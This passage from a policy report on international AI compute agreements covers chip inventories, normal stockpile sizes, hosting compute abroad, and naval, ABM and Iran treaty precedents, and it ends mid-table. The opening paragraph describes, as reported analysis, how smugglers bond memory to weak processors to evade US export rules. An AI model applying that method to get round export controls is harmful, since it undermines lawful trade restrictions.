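Counting finished chips can also miss the memory attached to them, as the 13 million memory stacks shipped to China show. US rules classify a package by its processor and ignore its memory. Stan writes that one smuggler exploits this by having Samsung and SK Hynix memory bonded to processors too weak for any data center and sending the packages to Hong Kong. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where technicians melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. A treaty that counted chips this way would have the same gap, so its inventory should list dies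 and memory separately.

### Chips made before tracking began

A tracking system that starts at the factory gate misses every chip that has already left. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia and Huawei together sold or made about 5.3 million AI chips in 2025 and will add 7.4 million in 2026. If tracking began in January 2027, 12.7 million chips from those two years alone would still have to be found. Even an unusually thorough inventory that located 99 percent of them would miss 127,000, more than the Gui'an tunnels have floor space for.

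Some people argue that hidden stockpiles will stop mattering as new production overwhelms the old stock. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Both arguments have some merit, depending on the threat. At Huawei's planned rate of improvement, a six-year-old chip does about 5 percent of a new chip's work, so a hidden stock would gradually stop mattering in a race between two growing powers. But if the worry is that someone will secretly train a model of a certain ability, hidden chips become more dangerous every year as algorithms improve.

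They also reject a system that relies on owners to declare their chips. Some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Smuggling makes this worse. Lohn testified that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and at 2025 prices each billion would buy about 32,000 H100s. Manufacturers' records show those chips going to other countries. A company that declared them would be admitting it had broken American law, so an accurate inventory would probably require a promise not to punish anyone for the chips they declared.

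Destroying existing chips would remove the problem. The draft treaty estimates that a country without chips or the factories to make them might take a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. It keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, even though this shortens the breakout time.

### How much stock is ordinary

An operator holds chips for two routine reasons: to replace those that fail and to install those that have just arrived. Its ordinary stock is roughly:

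*2 × (failures per month × months to get a replacement) + (installations per month × months from delivery to installation)*

The factor of 2 is a safety margin. An operator with 100,000 chips, a 10 percent annual failure rate and a 3-month wait for replacements would want about 5,000 spares. If it were also adding 50,000 chips a year, and each waited 2 months for installation, it would have about 8,300 more in boxes. The total would be about 13,300, or 13 percent of the chips it runs. An operator that isn't growing would need only 5 percent.

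These rates are assumptions, and inspectors could replace them with the operator's own repair and delivery records. A stock above the resulting figure is excess, but it may have an innocent explanation. A delayed building can leave a company with far more chips than it can plug in, as Microsoft's chief executive complained in 2025. Serial numbers would help inspectors tell chips that are waiting for a building from chips held in reserve. Waiting chips should leave storage once the building opens, while a reserve contains the same serial numbers year after year, or a constant number of chips if the owner rotates them.

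Manufacturers need a different rule because they always have parts in production. Epoch AI assumes that turning a memory wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes 5 months, so a company that makes 1.5 million chips a year has parts for about 625,000 in production at any time. Chinese firms would also want to hold a year or more of foreign components for as long as export controls threatened their supply. If the United States kept its controls and also signed an agreement to limit stockpiles, it would be asking China to give up the stocks that protect it from those controls.

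Even ordinary stocks can be large in total. Thirteen percent of all the AI chips in a large country could be more than its leading project uses. But operators have little reason to keep spares far from the machines they are meant for. A strike on an exposed site would also destroy any spares kept there, and the state would have to truck them out in view of its rivals before it could use them anywhere else.

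## Judging agreements to host compute abroad

In the worked example, moving compute abroad took 24 months without preparation, or 6 if the state had already agreed terms and reserved space. The protection from moving is political, because a rival that hits a data center in Abu Dhabi has attacked a country outside the dispute, even though the data center is about as easy to hit as one in Texas.

### The steps of a move

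A state that moves its compute abroad needs legal authority. It may have to change its own secrecy laws, obtain export licenses for the chips and get the host to promise not to seize them. Its security officials must clear the building and the people who work there. It also needs reserved floor space with power and cooling, and network links from home to the site. Finally, it transfers its data and models, and ships chips if the host has none to spare.

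| Step | What the state can finish in advance on paper | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | All of it | Nothing |
| Security clearance | Approval of plans and staff | A check of the finished building |
| Reserved capacity | The contract | Construction, unless the hall already exists |
| Network links | A contract for cable capacity | Connecting the building |
| Data and model transfer | A list of what to move | Copying, and shipping any chips |

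Suppose the 24 months consist of 6 for authority and clearance, 12 for the host to build and connect a hall, and 6 to ship and install the chips. Each stage starts only when the previous one ends, so the savings add up. Settling authority and clearance in advance saves 6 months, and having a hall already built saves 12. If the hall is also full of suitable chips, only the copying is left, and the breakout time falls from months to days.

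### Estonia's backup in Luxembourg

Estonia, which borders Russia, runs much of its government online. In 2015 it began planning to keep a copy of its most important records in another country. e-Estonia (2020), the state's information office for digital government, lists ten datasets for the backup, including the court files, the land registry and the population register.

Estonia could have put the servers in an embassy, but it was unclear whether the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects diplomatic missions, would cover the servers. Estonia did not want to be the first to test that in court, according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. Instead, it negotiated a separate treaty with Luxembourg, which the two prime ministers signed on June 20, 2017. The full text is in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill the Luxembourg government sent to parliament.

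Under the treaty, no Luxembourg official may enter the rooms without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency. No court can seize the equipment. Estonia may encrypt its communications and send storage devices by diplomatic courier, and Luxembourg must protect the rooms as well as it protects its own. Either side can end the arrangement with 24 months' notice. Even then, Luxembourg may hand the data only to an authorized Estonian representative. If it can't identify one, which might happen if another country occupied Estonia, it must guard the data as it does its own archives.

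Most of these terms would suit a state that wanted to shelter AI compute. The notice period alone would give it time to arrange another host, even if it had made no preparations. But the treaty covers equipment "used for the storage of data and information systems", and both governments must agree on what that equipment is, so Estonia would need Luxembourg's agreement to fill the rooms with AI chips.

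The legal work was slow. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on November 14, 2016, and Luxembourg's parliament voted for the treaty exactly a year later, according to the dossier in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023). That is twice the 6 months assumed above, even though both countries were friendly members of the European Union and the amount of equipment was modest. But neither was in a hurry, and Luxembourg could reuse the model. Monaco opened a similar "e-embassy" there in July 2021, according to Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

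### Ukraine's move in 2022

Ukraine had arranged far less. It had no hosting treaty, and nobody had settled what to save first, although Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, had worked with the government for years and had helped Ukrainian organizations with cyber defense as the invasion approached. On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded, AWS's Liam Maxwell met the Ukrainian ambassador for lunch in London, and they listed the essential records with pen and paper, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022).

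The first storage devices, each suitcase-sized and holding up to 80 terabytes, reached Poland on Saturday morning and Ukraine that night. Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* reports that by the fourth month of the war AWS had taken in more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) from 42 government authorities and many other organizations. PrivatBank, which serves 40 percent of the population, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes from 3,500 servers in less than 45 days. Microsoft did similar work for 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and companies, and much of the central government's most important work was running in the cloud within 10 weeks. The haste was justified because an early Russian missile attack hit a government data center.

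Accounts differ slightly on when Ukraine changed its law, which had required most government data to stay on servers inside the country. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) says the evacuation was made possible by an amendment that parliament passed on February 17, a week before the invasion. But the law firm Baker McKenzie (2021) had warned that the cloud law then in draft would take effect only six months after publication. In mid-March the cabinet and parliament both passed emergency measures that let state bodies put their systems and copies of public registers abroad, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*. Parliament's measure barred Russia's military and customs allies as hosts and was to lapse six months after martial law ended. Amazon's devices had arrived more than two weeks before the March measures,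 so some of the copying may have begun before the legal changes were complete.

Estonia took a year to complete a legal step that Ukraine completed in weeks while under bombardment. A frightened government can pass a law in a few days, so a rival should not count on the legal work to give it much warning.

### Why AI training is harder to move

Ukraine could move so quickly because the machines it moved to were already running. The cloud companies had data centers all over Europe, and the extra load was small for them. If each of PrivatBank's 3,500 servers drew 500 watts, the bank needed 1.75 megawatts. The 107,000-chip hall in the Gui'an estimate would need more than 120 times as much power.

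An AI model is easier to copy than a bank's records. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A snapshot from which training can resume is perhaps eight times as large, because it includes the optimizer's working values. Those 16 terabytes would fit on one of Amazon's devices, and a 100-gigabit link could send them in about 20 minutes. Training data can be much bulkier, especially if it includes video, but even Ukraine's 10 petabytes would take about nine days on the same link. A state could also send the data years ahead and keep the copy up to date, as any prudent company does with its backups.

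The difficulty is finding chips to run the model on. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips that exchange results constantly, so spare servers spread across twenty cities are of little use. Cloud companies are unlikely to have an idle cluster of that size while customers are waiting for compute, so the state would have to ship its own chips. At 1.5 tonnes each, the 2,200 racks in the Gui'an estimate weigh 3,300 tonnes and would need 33 flights carrying 100 tonnes each. The flights would take a few weeks, and installation would take longer.

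The alternative is to take over chips already running abroad, so the large AI data centers now being built in other countries matter more for a vulnerability agreement than any hosting treaty does.

### Frontier data centers in the Gulf

The largest of these projects is the UAE's 5-gigawatt campus. The American and Emirati presidents unveiled it in May 2025, when work was starting on its first gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In December 2026 the developer finished the two buildings that will house the first 200 megawatts and began commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that the developer is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, a different emirate.

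The first two buildings took about 19 months from the unveiling, a period that included a war, and they still have to be commissioned. So 24 months seems about right for unprepared hosting on this scale. At the Torus units' power use per chip, 200 megawatts would run about 96,000 chips, nearly as many as in the clusters that train the largest models.

Control of the campus is divided. G42, which leads the project, is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The 2025 agreement allows the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year. G42 reportedly gets a fifth of them, and the rest presumably go to American companies' sites in the country. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, Reuters reported in September. The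 first batch of chips arrived in May 2026, a year after the deal, according to the UAE's ambassador in Washington, quoted in Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

Part of that year went to getting export licenses, a requirement the US has since largely removed. Under a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, the UAE government and approved companies can receive AI chips without a license. Everyone else in the country still needs one, and the usual bans on particular users and uses still apply. The approved companies include the Emirati company G42 and its affiliate Core42, as well as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United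 Arab Emirates*, 2026).

The obvious motives for the rule are to reward an ally for its help against Iran and to let American companies sell more. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Commerce Department also obtained a renewed promise from the UAE to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. But the rule is also a hedging preparation by the definition used here, because an American company that wanted to move a cluster to Abu Dhabi could now skip a step that used to take months. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room to debate such exports. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected for a different reason, that the technology might leak to China.

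Saudi Arabia is following with Humain, a company backed by its sovereign wealth fund. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centers and says the war has not delayed them, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In September it was still seeking its first $2.5 billion from investors, which would pay for about 80 megawatts at Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion a gigawatt.

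### Which work belongs abroad

Brookings, a Washington think tank, began a nine-month study of this question in August 2026. Its paper *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that the United States should ask which work can go to which country, and on what conditions, instead of whether frontier compute can go abroad. The paper describes the problem and leaves the answer to later papers.

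Brookings distinguishes between inference and training. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer queries, benefits from being near its users because signals take time to travel. Training can happen almost anywhere. Brookings is most concerned about sites that develop new models, including those that run inference for research. A thief could steal the model there, local law could force a company to disclose data, and the host could use its control of the site as leverage in a later dispute.

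Running inference at a site abroad would give an inspector only weak evidence that the site is innocent. The same chips can often do both inference and research, so an inference site is also reserve capacity for research. Some inference also gains little from being near users. A signal from Abu Dhabi to Virginia and back takes about a tenth of a second, which matters in a spoken conversation but hardly at all for an AI agent that works on a task for an hour.

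In *Global Compute and National Security* (Center for a New American Security, 2025), Egan proposes keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, such as Britain and Australia, and offering other partners less powerful compute. This would not preserve a vulnerability agreement for long, though it may be good policy for keeping a lead. By Egan's figure, the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, so a foreign cluster with an eighth of the compute needed to train today's best model could train an equally capable one two years from now.

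### Whether the host would go through with it

Hosts can refuse compute even in peacetime, over ordinary matters. The town council of Gross-Gerau, near Frankfurt, turned down a €2.5 billion data center that the American company Vantage wanted to build, according to DW's *Data centers* (2026). In a crisis, a host would have to decide whether to let in compute that a great power was threatening to destroy, and a signed agreement would not guarantee its consent. Under the Luxembourg treaty, a dispute goes to three arbitrators, and choosing them can take more than three months. A state that needed 6 months to move could lose half of that time before the hearing began.

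Once the chips arrive, the host can also threaten to keep them or cut off their power. An owner who distrusts the host will value the agreement much less, but a rival who wants to be safe has to assume that the host will cooperate. A hosting agreement may therefore worry the rival more than it helps the owner, in which case the owner would lose relatively little by giving it up in a negotiation.

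The political protection gained by hosting compute abroad is also uncertain. Iranian strikes in March 2026 took out a good part of the cloud in two countries, although Maxwell had told the Los Angeles Times in 2022, "You can't take out the cloud with a cruise missile." In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. Reuters confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

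Iran did not regard the UAE as outside the dispute, and China might not either. A host with American bases is more likely to agree to take compute in a crisis, but it is also more likely to be a target already. A neutral host offers more political protection but has more reason to refuse. Close allies are probably the best protected hosts. Luxembourg, for example, belongs to NATO, so an attack on a data center there could bring in the whole alliance. That would deter most missile strikes, but not hackers or bribed employees, who may find a foreign site easier to enter.

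A host can also harden the compute it holds. The UAE's redesign may include blast-resistant concrete, missile interceptors and backup cooling, as well as the underground halls. A vulnerability agreement signed only by the United States and China would not stop a third country from burying the machines that run American models.

### What a treaty could see

Some hosting arrangements are at least partly public. The US government publishes the names of the companies that can receive AI chips in the UAE without a license. Luxembourg's parliament printed every article of its treaty with Estonia, which sets out Estonia's legal rights. But the treaty leaves the rent and conditions to a separate lease, and the trade site GovInsider reported that the location of Estonia's servers was to "remain secret".

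Frontier compute on the scale of 200 megawatts can't be hidden inside a commercial data center the way a few racks can. Iran seems to have located Stargate UAE before its location was public. A treaty could also require each party to declare its leases and capacity reservations abroad, and inspectors could compare the declarations with company accounts. At Stargate UAE's price, 200 megawatts costs about $6 billion, which is hard to leave out of those accounts.

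Inspectors could not find a private promise. A host might sign a one-page letter agreeing to clear other customers out of its halls in an emergency and give the space to a particular government. The letter requires no construction or payment, and the halls look the same with or without it. If the government's own companies run the site, the government may not even need a letter, because it could order them to hand over the chips.

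A limit on hosting agreements would therefore miss the most useful ones. Counting the AI chips that a party's companies own or rent abroad would be more reliable, regardless of the contracts' terms. A complete ban on hosting compute abroad, like the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's ban on missile defenses abroad, would be simpler, but it would hurt the United States much more than China. American companies are building AI data centers around the world, while Chinese-owned sites abroad still need a license for advanced American chips. China could rent time on other companies' machines, which a count of only owned chips would miss.

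Inspectors would also have to enter the host country, which might not be a party to the agreement and could turn them away at the border. Getting into the rooms that hold the equipment might be easier. Under terms like Estonia's, the state that owns the equipment decides who may enter those rooms, so a party that was complying could let the inspectors in itself.

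## How earlier treaties limited preparations

States have limited preparations before. In 1922 the five leading naval powers agreed not to fit out merchant ships for conversion into warships. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on where they could put large radars, and in 2015 Iran agreed to let inspectors count its spare centrifuge parts. All three agreements were meant to preserve warning time. Compliance with some clauses depended on things a government could measure or see from a satellite, while compliance with others depended on what the owner of a ship or radar intended to do with it. One dispute about a radar's purpose lasted six years.

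### Merchant ships in the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy could each have. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of battleships and 135,000 tons of carriers each, and Japan 315,000 tons of battleships and 81,000 tons of carriers (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

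Britain and Germany had armed liners when war came in 1914, and a country with many liners could have done the same to get around these caps. Article XIV therefore banned peacetime "preparations" in merchant ships for installing weapons that would turn them into warships. The only exception was that owners could stiffen the decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches.

The exception could be checked physically, because a naval architect can work out from the beams under a deck how heavy a gun it will support. Whether other preparations broke the ban depended on their purpose. Extra height between decks would suit either an aircraft hangar or bulky cargo, and the treaty provided no inspectors to find out which the owner intended. The parties exchanged the dates, tonnage and dimensions of new battleships and carriers, but no information about liners.

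The drafters were much more exact about the warships that each side had to scrap. Within six months, the owner had to remove or destroy a ship's guns, ammunition and other listed equipment, along with either its side armor or its main engines. Within eighteen months, it had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. The initial work quickly made the ship useless in battle, and the final disposal made that permanent. Anyone who could get near the dockyard could check whether each stage had been completed.

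### Japan's convertible ships

Under the 1922 treaty, a warship counted as a carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons and had the "specific and exclusive purpose" of carrying aircraft. Japan designed a carrier of about 8,000 tons, the *Ryujo*, to stay outside the definition. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, agreed at London in 1930, closed this gap by counting carriers of every size.

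By 1934 Japan had committed nearly all of its 81,000-ton carrier allowance to ships it had built or planned. But submarine tenders, the floating bases that supply submarines, didn't count toward any cap if they met conditions in the London treaty. An exempt ship could carry at most four guns larger than 3 inches and, if it could launch aircraft, at most three aircraft. It could not have armor, a means of landing aircraft, or a design speed above 20 knots.

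Japan's tender *Taigei* entered service in 1934. *Submarine Tenders* (1943), by the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence, lists her with four 5-inch guns, three aircraft and a top speed of 20 knots, exactly the treaty limit on all three counts. She was 647 feet long, while the older tender on the same sheet was 227. The treaty's conditions were physical and easy to check, but most covered things a shipyard could add later. They did not limit the length of the hull, and a carrier needs a long hull, which takes years to build.

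Two more tenders, *Tsurugisaki* and *Takasaki*, followed under Japan's 1934 building program. According to the warship reference site Navypedia, their design allowed for fast conversion to carriers. The site lists *Tsurugisaki* with four 5-inch guns and three seaplanes, again at the treaty's limits, but with a speed of 29 knots, which was over the limit. Japan commissioned her in January 1939, two years after the treaty expired. If the navy already intended that speed in 1934, the design breached the treaty, but other governments could have learned this only by seeing the plans.

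Japan also converted liners into carriers. Haze Gray, a naval history site, describes two large liners, *Izumo Maru* and *Kashiwara Maru*, as products of a "Shadow Program" and intended for easy conversion. The navy heavily subsidized both. Three smaller liners became slower carriers that Japan used mostly for escort and for ferrying aircraft. They entered the fleet in September 1941, May 1942 and November 1942, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Japanese aircraft carrier Kaiyō*.

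| Original ship | Carrier | Approximate conversion time | Treaty limits when Japan designed the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Takasaki* | *Zuiho* | 1 to 2 years, to December 1940 (accounts differ on the start) | London conditions for tenders |
| *Tsurugisaki* | *Shoho* | A little over a year, from November 1940 | London conditions for tenders |
| *Taigei* | *Ryuho* | 12 months, to November 1942 | London conditions for tenders |
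| *Kasuga Maru*, *Yawata Maru*, *Nitta Maru* | *Taiyo*, *Unyo*, *Chuyo* | 4 to 6 months each | None in force when construction began |
| *Izumo Maru*, *Kashiwara Maru* | *Hiyo*, *Junyo* | About 18 to 20 months, starting from unfinished hulls | None in force when construction began |

Japanese planners had reportedly expected converting a tender into a carrier to take about three months. The work took at least four times as long, partly because the yards replaced the unreliable diesel engines with turbines. *Taigei*'s weak hull also needed strengthening, and an American bomber hit her in the dockyard in April 1942. But the large carrier *Shokaku* took 44 months from keel laying to commissioning, so even a 12-month conversion saved more than two and a half years.

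Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. It began building all five liners after that, when Article XIV no longer applied, so their conversion did not evade the treaty, although people sometimes describe it that way. The tenders are a better test of Article XIV, and they show a different weakness. The article covered merchant ships, and tenders belonged to the navy, so a state could avoid the ban on preparations by making them in a kind of ship that the ban did not mention.

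American intelligence was slow to notice some of the conversions. The June 1943 sheet still listed *Taigei* as a 20-knot tender, seven months after she had joined the fleet as a carrier. But another sheet, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Escort Aircraft Carriers* (August 1943), correctly identified *Zuiho* as the former *Takasaki* and one of the larger carriers as the former *Izumo Maru*. Japan was hiding everything it could during the war, so a peacetime observer would have had an easier job, but would still have seen only a tender.

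### Bases in the Pacific

Article XIX of the Washington Naval Treaty limited preparations on land by requiring the United States, Britain and Japan to keep the "status quo" of their fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific. A fleet that fights thousands of miles from home needs docks, fuel and repair shops, and a harbor takes years to equip. The United States left Guam and the Philippines without a major base, which made it hard for its larger fleet to operate near Japan. In return, Japan accepted a smaller fleet.

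Article XIX of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty defined what maintaining the "status quo" meant, whereas the 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran left the phrase undefined. In the territories the article covered, the parties could not build new bases or fortifications, expand their facilities for repairing and maintaining naval forces, or add to their coastal defenses. They could still repair and replace worn-out weapons and equipment as was customary in peacetime. The article named the Japanese island groups it covered, set the boundary for British possessions at 110 degrees east, and exempted Hawaii.

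This made the clause fairly easy to check, because dry docks and coastal batteries are large and their locations are known, though the word "customary" left some room for argument. A bigger difficulty was that Japan kept most foreigners out of the Pacific islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate, which separately banned fortifications there. Many Americans suspected secret bases. Historians have found little sign of serious military building on those islands before the late 1930s, though airfields and harbors that Japan had described as civilian became useful in the war.

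Weapons and Warfare argues that Article XIX left Japan the dominant military power in the western Pacific, which the parties had meant to make a zone of peace. Part of that dominance outlasted the treaty. The United States could fortify Guam from 1937, but Congress refused to fund the work in 1939, and Japan took the island within days of attacking Pearl Harbor. A state that gives up a slow preparation still needs time to complete it after the agreement ends.

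### Why the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited radars

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, let each superpower defend two small areas against long-range missiles. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles. Each side could therefore count on its own missiles getting through.

In Article I of the ABM Treaty, each side promised not to deploy a defense of its whole territory or "to provide a base for such a defense", meaning a foundation to build on. The clause covered preparations of every kind but gave no test for deciding whether an activity counted as one. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* says that in 1985 the US government reported that several Soviet activities, taken together, suggested Moscow might be preparing a national defense. The Soviet Union could not disprove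 such a charge, and the United States could prove it only by finding the defense itself.

The negotiators made the promise more concrete by limiting particular equipment. A missile defense of that period needed interceptors, launchers and large radars to find the incoming warheads and guide the interceptors to them. A country could build and store interceptors in secret, but the radars took much longer to build and stood in the open. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes the Soviet Daryal type, which had a receiving antenna 80 meters square and a separate transmitter up to 1.5 kilometers away. The Soviet government ordered the first two in 1975, and they began operating in 1984 and 1985. Limits on large radars would therefore give each side years of warning before the other could have a working national defense.

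But the superpowers also needed large radars to warn them of an attack, and a warning radar can do part of the work of a missile defense. Article VI(b) therefore required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward. There they could detect approaching missiles but could not track warheads across the interior, as a defense of the interior requires. They were also easier to attack. The rule interfered very little with the radars' legitimate use, and satellite photographs showed where each radar was and which way it faced.

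The two delegations also set a limit on size, in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). It applied to phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and so can track many objects at once:

*average power in watts × antenna area in square meters ≤ 3,000,000*

According to Podvig, a Daryal transmitter's antenna measures 30 by 40 meters, or 1,200 square meters. At that size, the limit allows an average power of only 2,500 watts. A long-range radar needs far more, so observers could usually tell from the antenna's size that a radar exceeded the limit, without measuring its power.

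The statement had exceptions, though, for radars that tracked objects in space or served as *national technical means*, a state's own satellites and sensors for checking the other side. These exceptions made a good physical test depend partly on a radar's purpose, and a radar that tracks satellites can look like one that tracks warheads.

The treaty also blocked some less obvious preparations. It counted components under construction or in storage, and it banned mobile launchers and radars, which a state could have produced in quantity and set up quickly. In the 1970s the Soviet Union tested a modular radar that crews could assemble on a prepared site in months rather than the years earlier types had taken. If the Soviet Union had mass-produced it, the limits on large radars would have caused much less delay. The radar probably complied with the treaty, because American negotiators had earlier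 described "mobile" as meaning designed to move frequently, and this radar was not.

Article IX banned deploying missile defenses abroad or giving them to other states, and an agreed statement extended this to blueprints, which are harder to see than a radar or launcher on foreign soil. The Soviet Union complained most about two American early-warning radars, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, which the United States was rebuilding as phased arrays. Because they stood outside American territory, they would have broken Article VI(b) if they counted as new radars. The United States replied that they predated the treaty, which allowed modernization. The dispute was over whether a rebuilt radar is a new one, and a better definition could have settled it in advance.

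### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a new set of early-warning radars, including one to close a gap in the northeast, where American submarines could fire from the Pacific. A site that complied with the treaty, such as Norilsk in the far north, had a harsh climate and little infrastructure. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, the defense minister and the General Staff chose a cheaper inland site near Yeniseysk, north of Krasnoyarsk and about 740 kilometers from the nearest border. Their cover story was that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

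An American satellite found the radar in July 1983. A declassified CIA report estimated that the Soviets had been building it for two to two and a half years, and that the outside could be complete by 1986. American intelligence had therefore missed one of the largest structures in Siberia for at least two years. The United States still had years to respond, because the radar would need more work after the building was finished. A state with a tunnel and power ready could break out in 12 months, so the same delay in detection would leave no time to respond.

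The United States took the matter to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum that the treaty had set up for such questions. There the dispute turned to the radar's purpose. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. The Americans replied that it matched the other Soviet early-warning radars, filled the one big gap in their coverage and faced the wrong way for a space tracker.

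American officials disagreed about how much the radar mattered. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* described it as a possible "battle manager" for a national network of interceptors. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that the Pentagon saw it as a possible "long lead time element" of such a defense. But Robert Gates of the CIA told Congress that fixed radars were easy targets and that analysts differed on how well this one would suit a missile defense. The doubters were probably right, because the radar worked at a low frequency, which gave poor tracking data and let nuclear explosions easily blind it.

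Hardly anyone in Washington disputed the violation, even among those who thought the radar harmless. If it was an early-warning radar, its location violated the treaty, whatever the reason for building it there. The location rule therefore worked well wherever it applied. The Soviet Union could contest the violation only by claiming that the radar was for space tracking, which the treaty exempted.

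Soviet officials acknowledged the violation in private long before they did so in public. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) published a memo of December 1986 in which Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party arms specialist, admitted it. In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took members of Congress and journalists to the site, and their visit did more to settle the question of the radar's purpose than four years of diplomatic exchanges had. The visitors took more than a thousand photographs and found a shoddy, unfinished building with ordinary windows and no protection against nuclear blast, which fitted an early-warning radar far better than the control center of a nuclear battle.

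The visit did not settle the dispute. In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced a one-year halt to construction. Secretary of State George Shultz replied that only dismantling the radar would be enough. Hoffman shows that in November the Soviet ministers in charge of arms control still wanted something in return for dismantling it. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if Washington agreed to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* shows that Shultz's staff considered letting the Soviets salvage some of their investment.

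The Soviet Union dropped its conditions in September 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament on October 23 that the radar station had violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth, but Hoffman notes that Shevardnadze had signed the ministers' memo two years earlier. Crews began dismantling the radar the following May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

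That was nearly seven years after the discovery, long enough for the Soviet Union to have finished the radar if it had kept building. The outcome depended heavily on Gorbachev, who wanted a treaty on nuclear missiles and could not get one while the radar stood. A less accommodating leader might have used the argument about space tracking to delay.

A smaller dispute was settled faster, in less than two years. In 1987 American intelligence spotted parts of two dismantled missile-defense radars near a factory in Gomel, far from any permitted site, and the United States called this an illegal deployment. The Soviets invited American inspectors, who saw that the equipment was in pieces. When the United States still objected, the Soviets destroyed it. Giving up a few old parts was also a much smaller loss than giving up a new radar.

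The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, after the required six months' notice. A year later, Boese, in *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty*, found neither a working American defense nor an arms race. The first interceptors went into silos in Alaska in 2004, about two and a half years after the notice. They relied at first on Cobra Dane, a large phased-array radar in the Aleutian Islands, built in the 1970s to observe Soviet missile tests. The treaty's limit on radar size had not applied to Cobra Dane because it was used for treaty monitoring. Having a radar already built for a sound peaceful purpose saved the United States years of construction when its policy changed.

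### How Iran's one-year breakout time became a set of limits

For the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear agreement reached with Iran in July 2015, American negotiators started from the goal of keeping Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that before the deal, Iran would have needed two to three months.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235. A power reactor typically uses uranium with 3 to 5 percent and a weapon about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, and engineers measure their output in *separative work units*. The time is roughly:

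*breakout time = work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly work of each)*

Producing about 28 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, a common yardstick for one bomb, takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work if a state starts from natural uranium, but only about 1,500 if it starts from uranium already enriched to 3.67 percent. Most of the work is in getting from 0.7 percent, the level in natural uranium, to 3.67 percent. A stock of low-enriched uranium is therefore a very effective preparation, even though a power plant can use it as fuel.

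Before the agreement, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, some 10,000 of them running, and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The agreement left it 5,060 centrifuges for enriching uranium, all of an old model, and 300 kilograms of uranium gas (or the equivalent) enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. That gas would supply about a quarter of the enriched uranium needed for a bomb, and Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium. Doing both would take about 4,200 units of enrichment work. The table assumes each centrifuge does 0.9 units a year.

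| Centrifuges running | With a large low-enriched stock | With only 300 kg |
|---|---|---|
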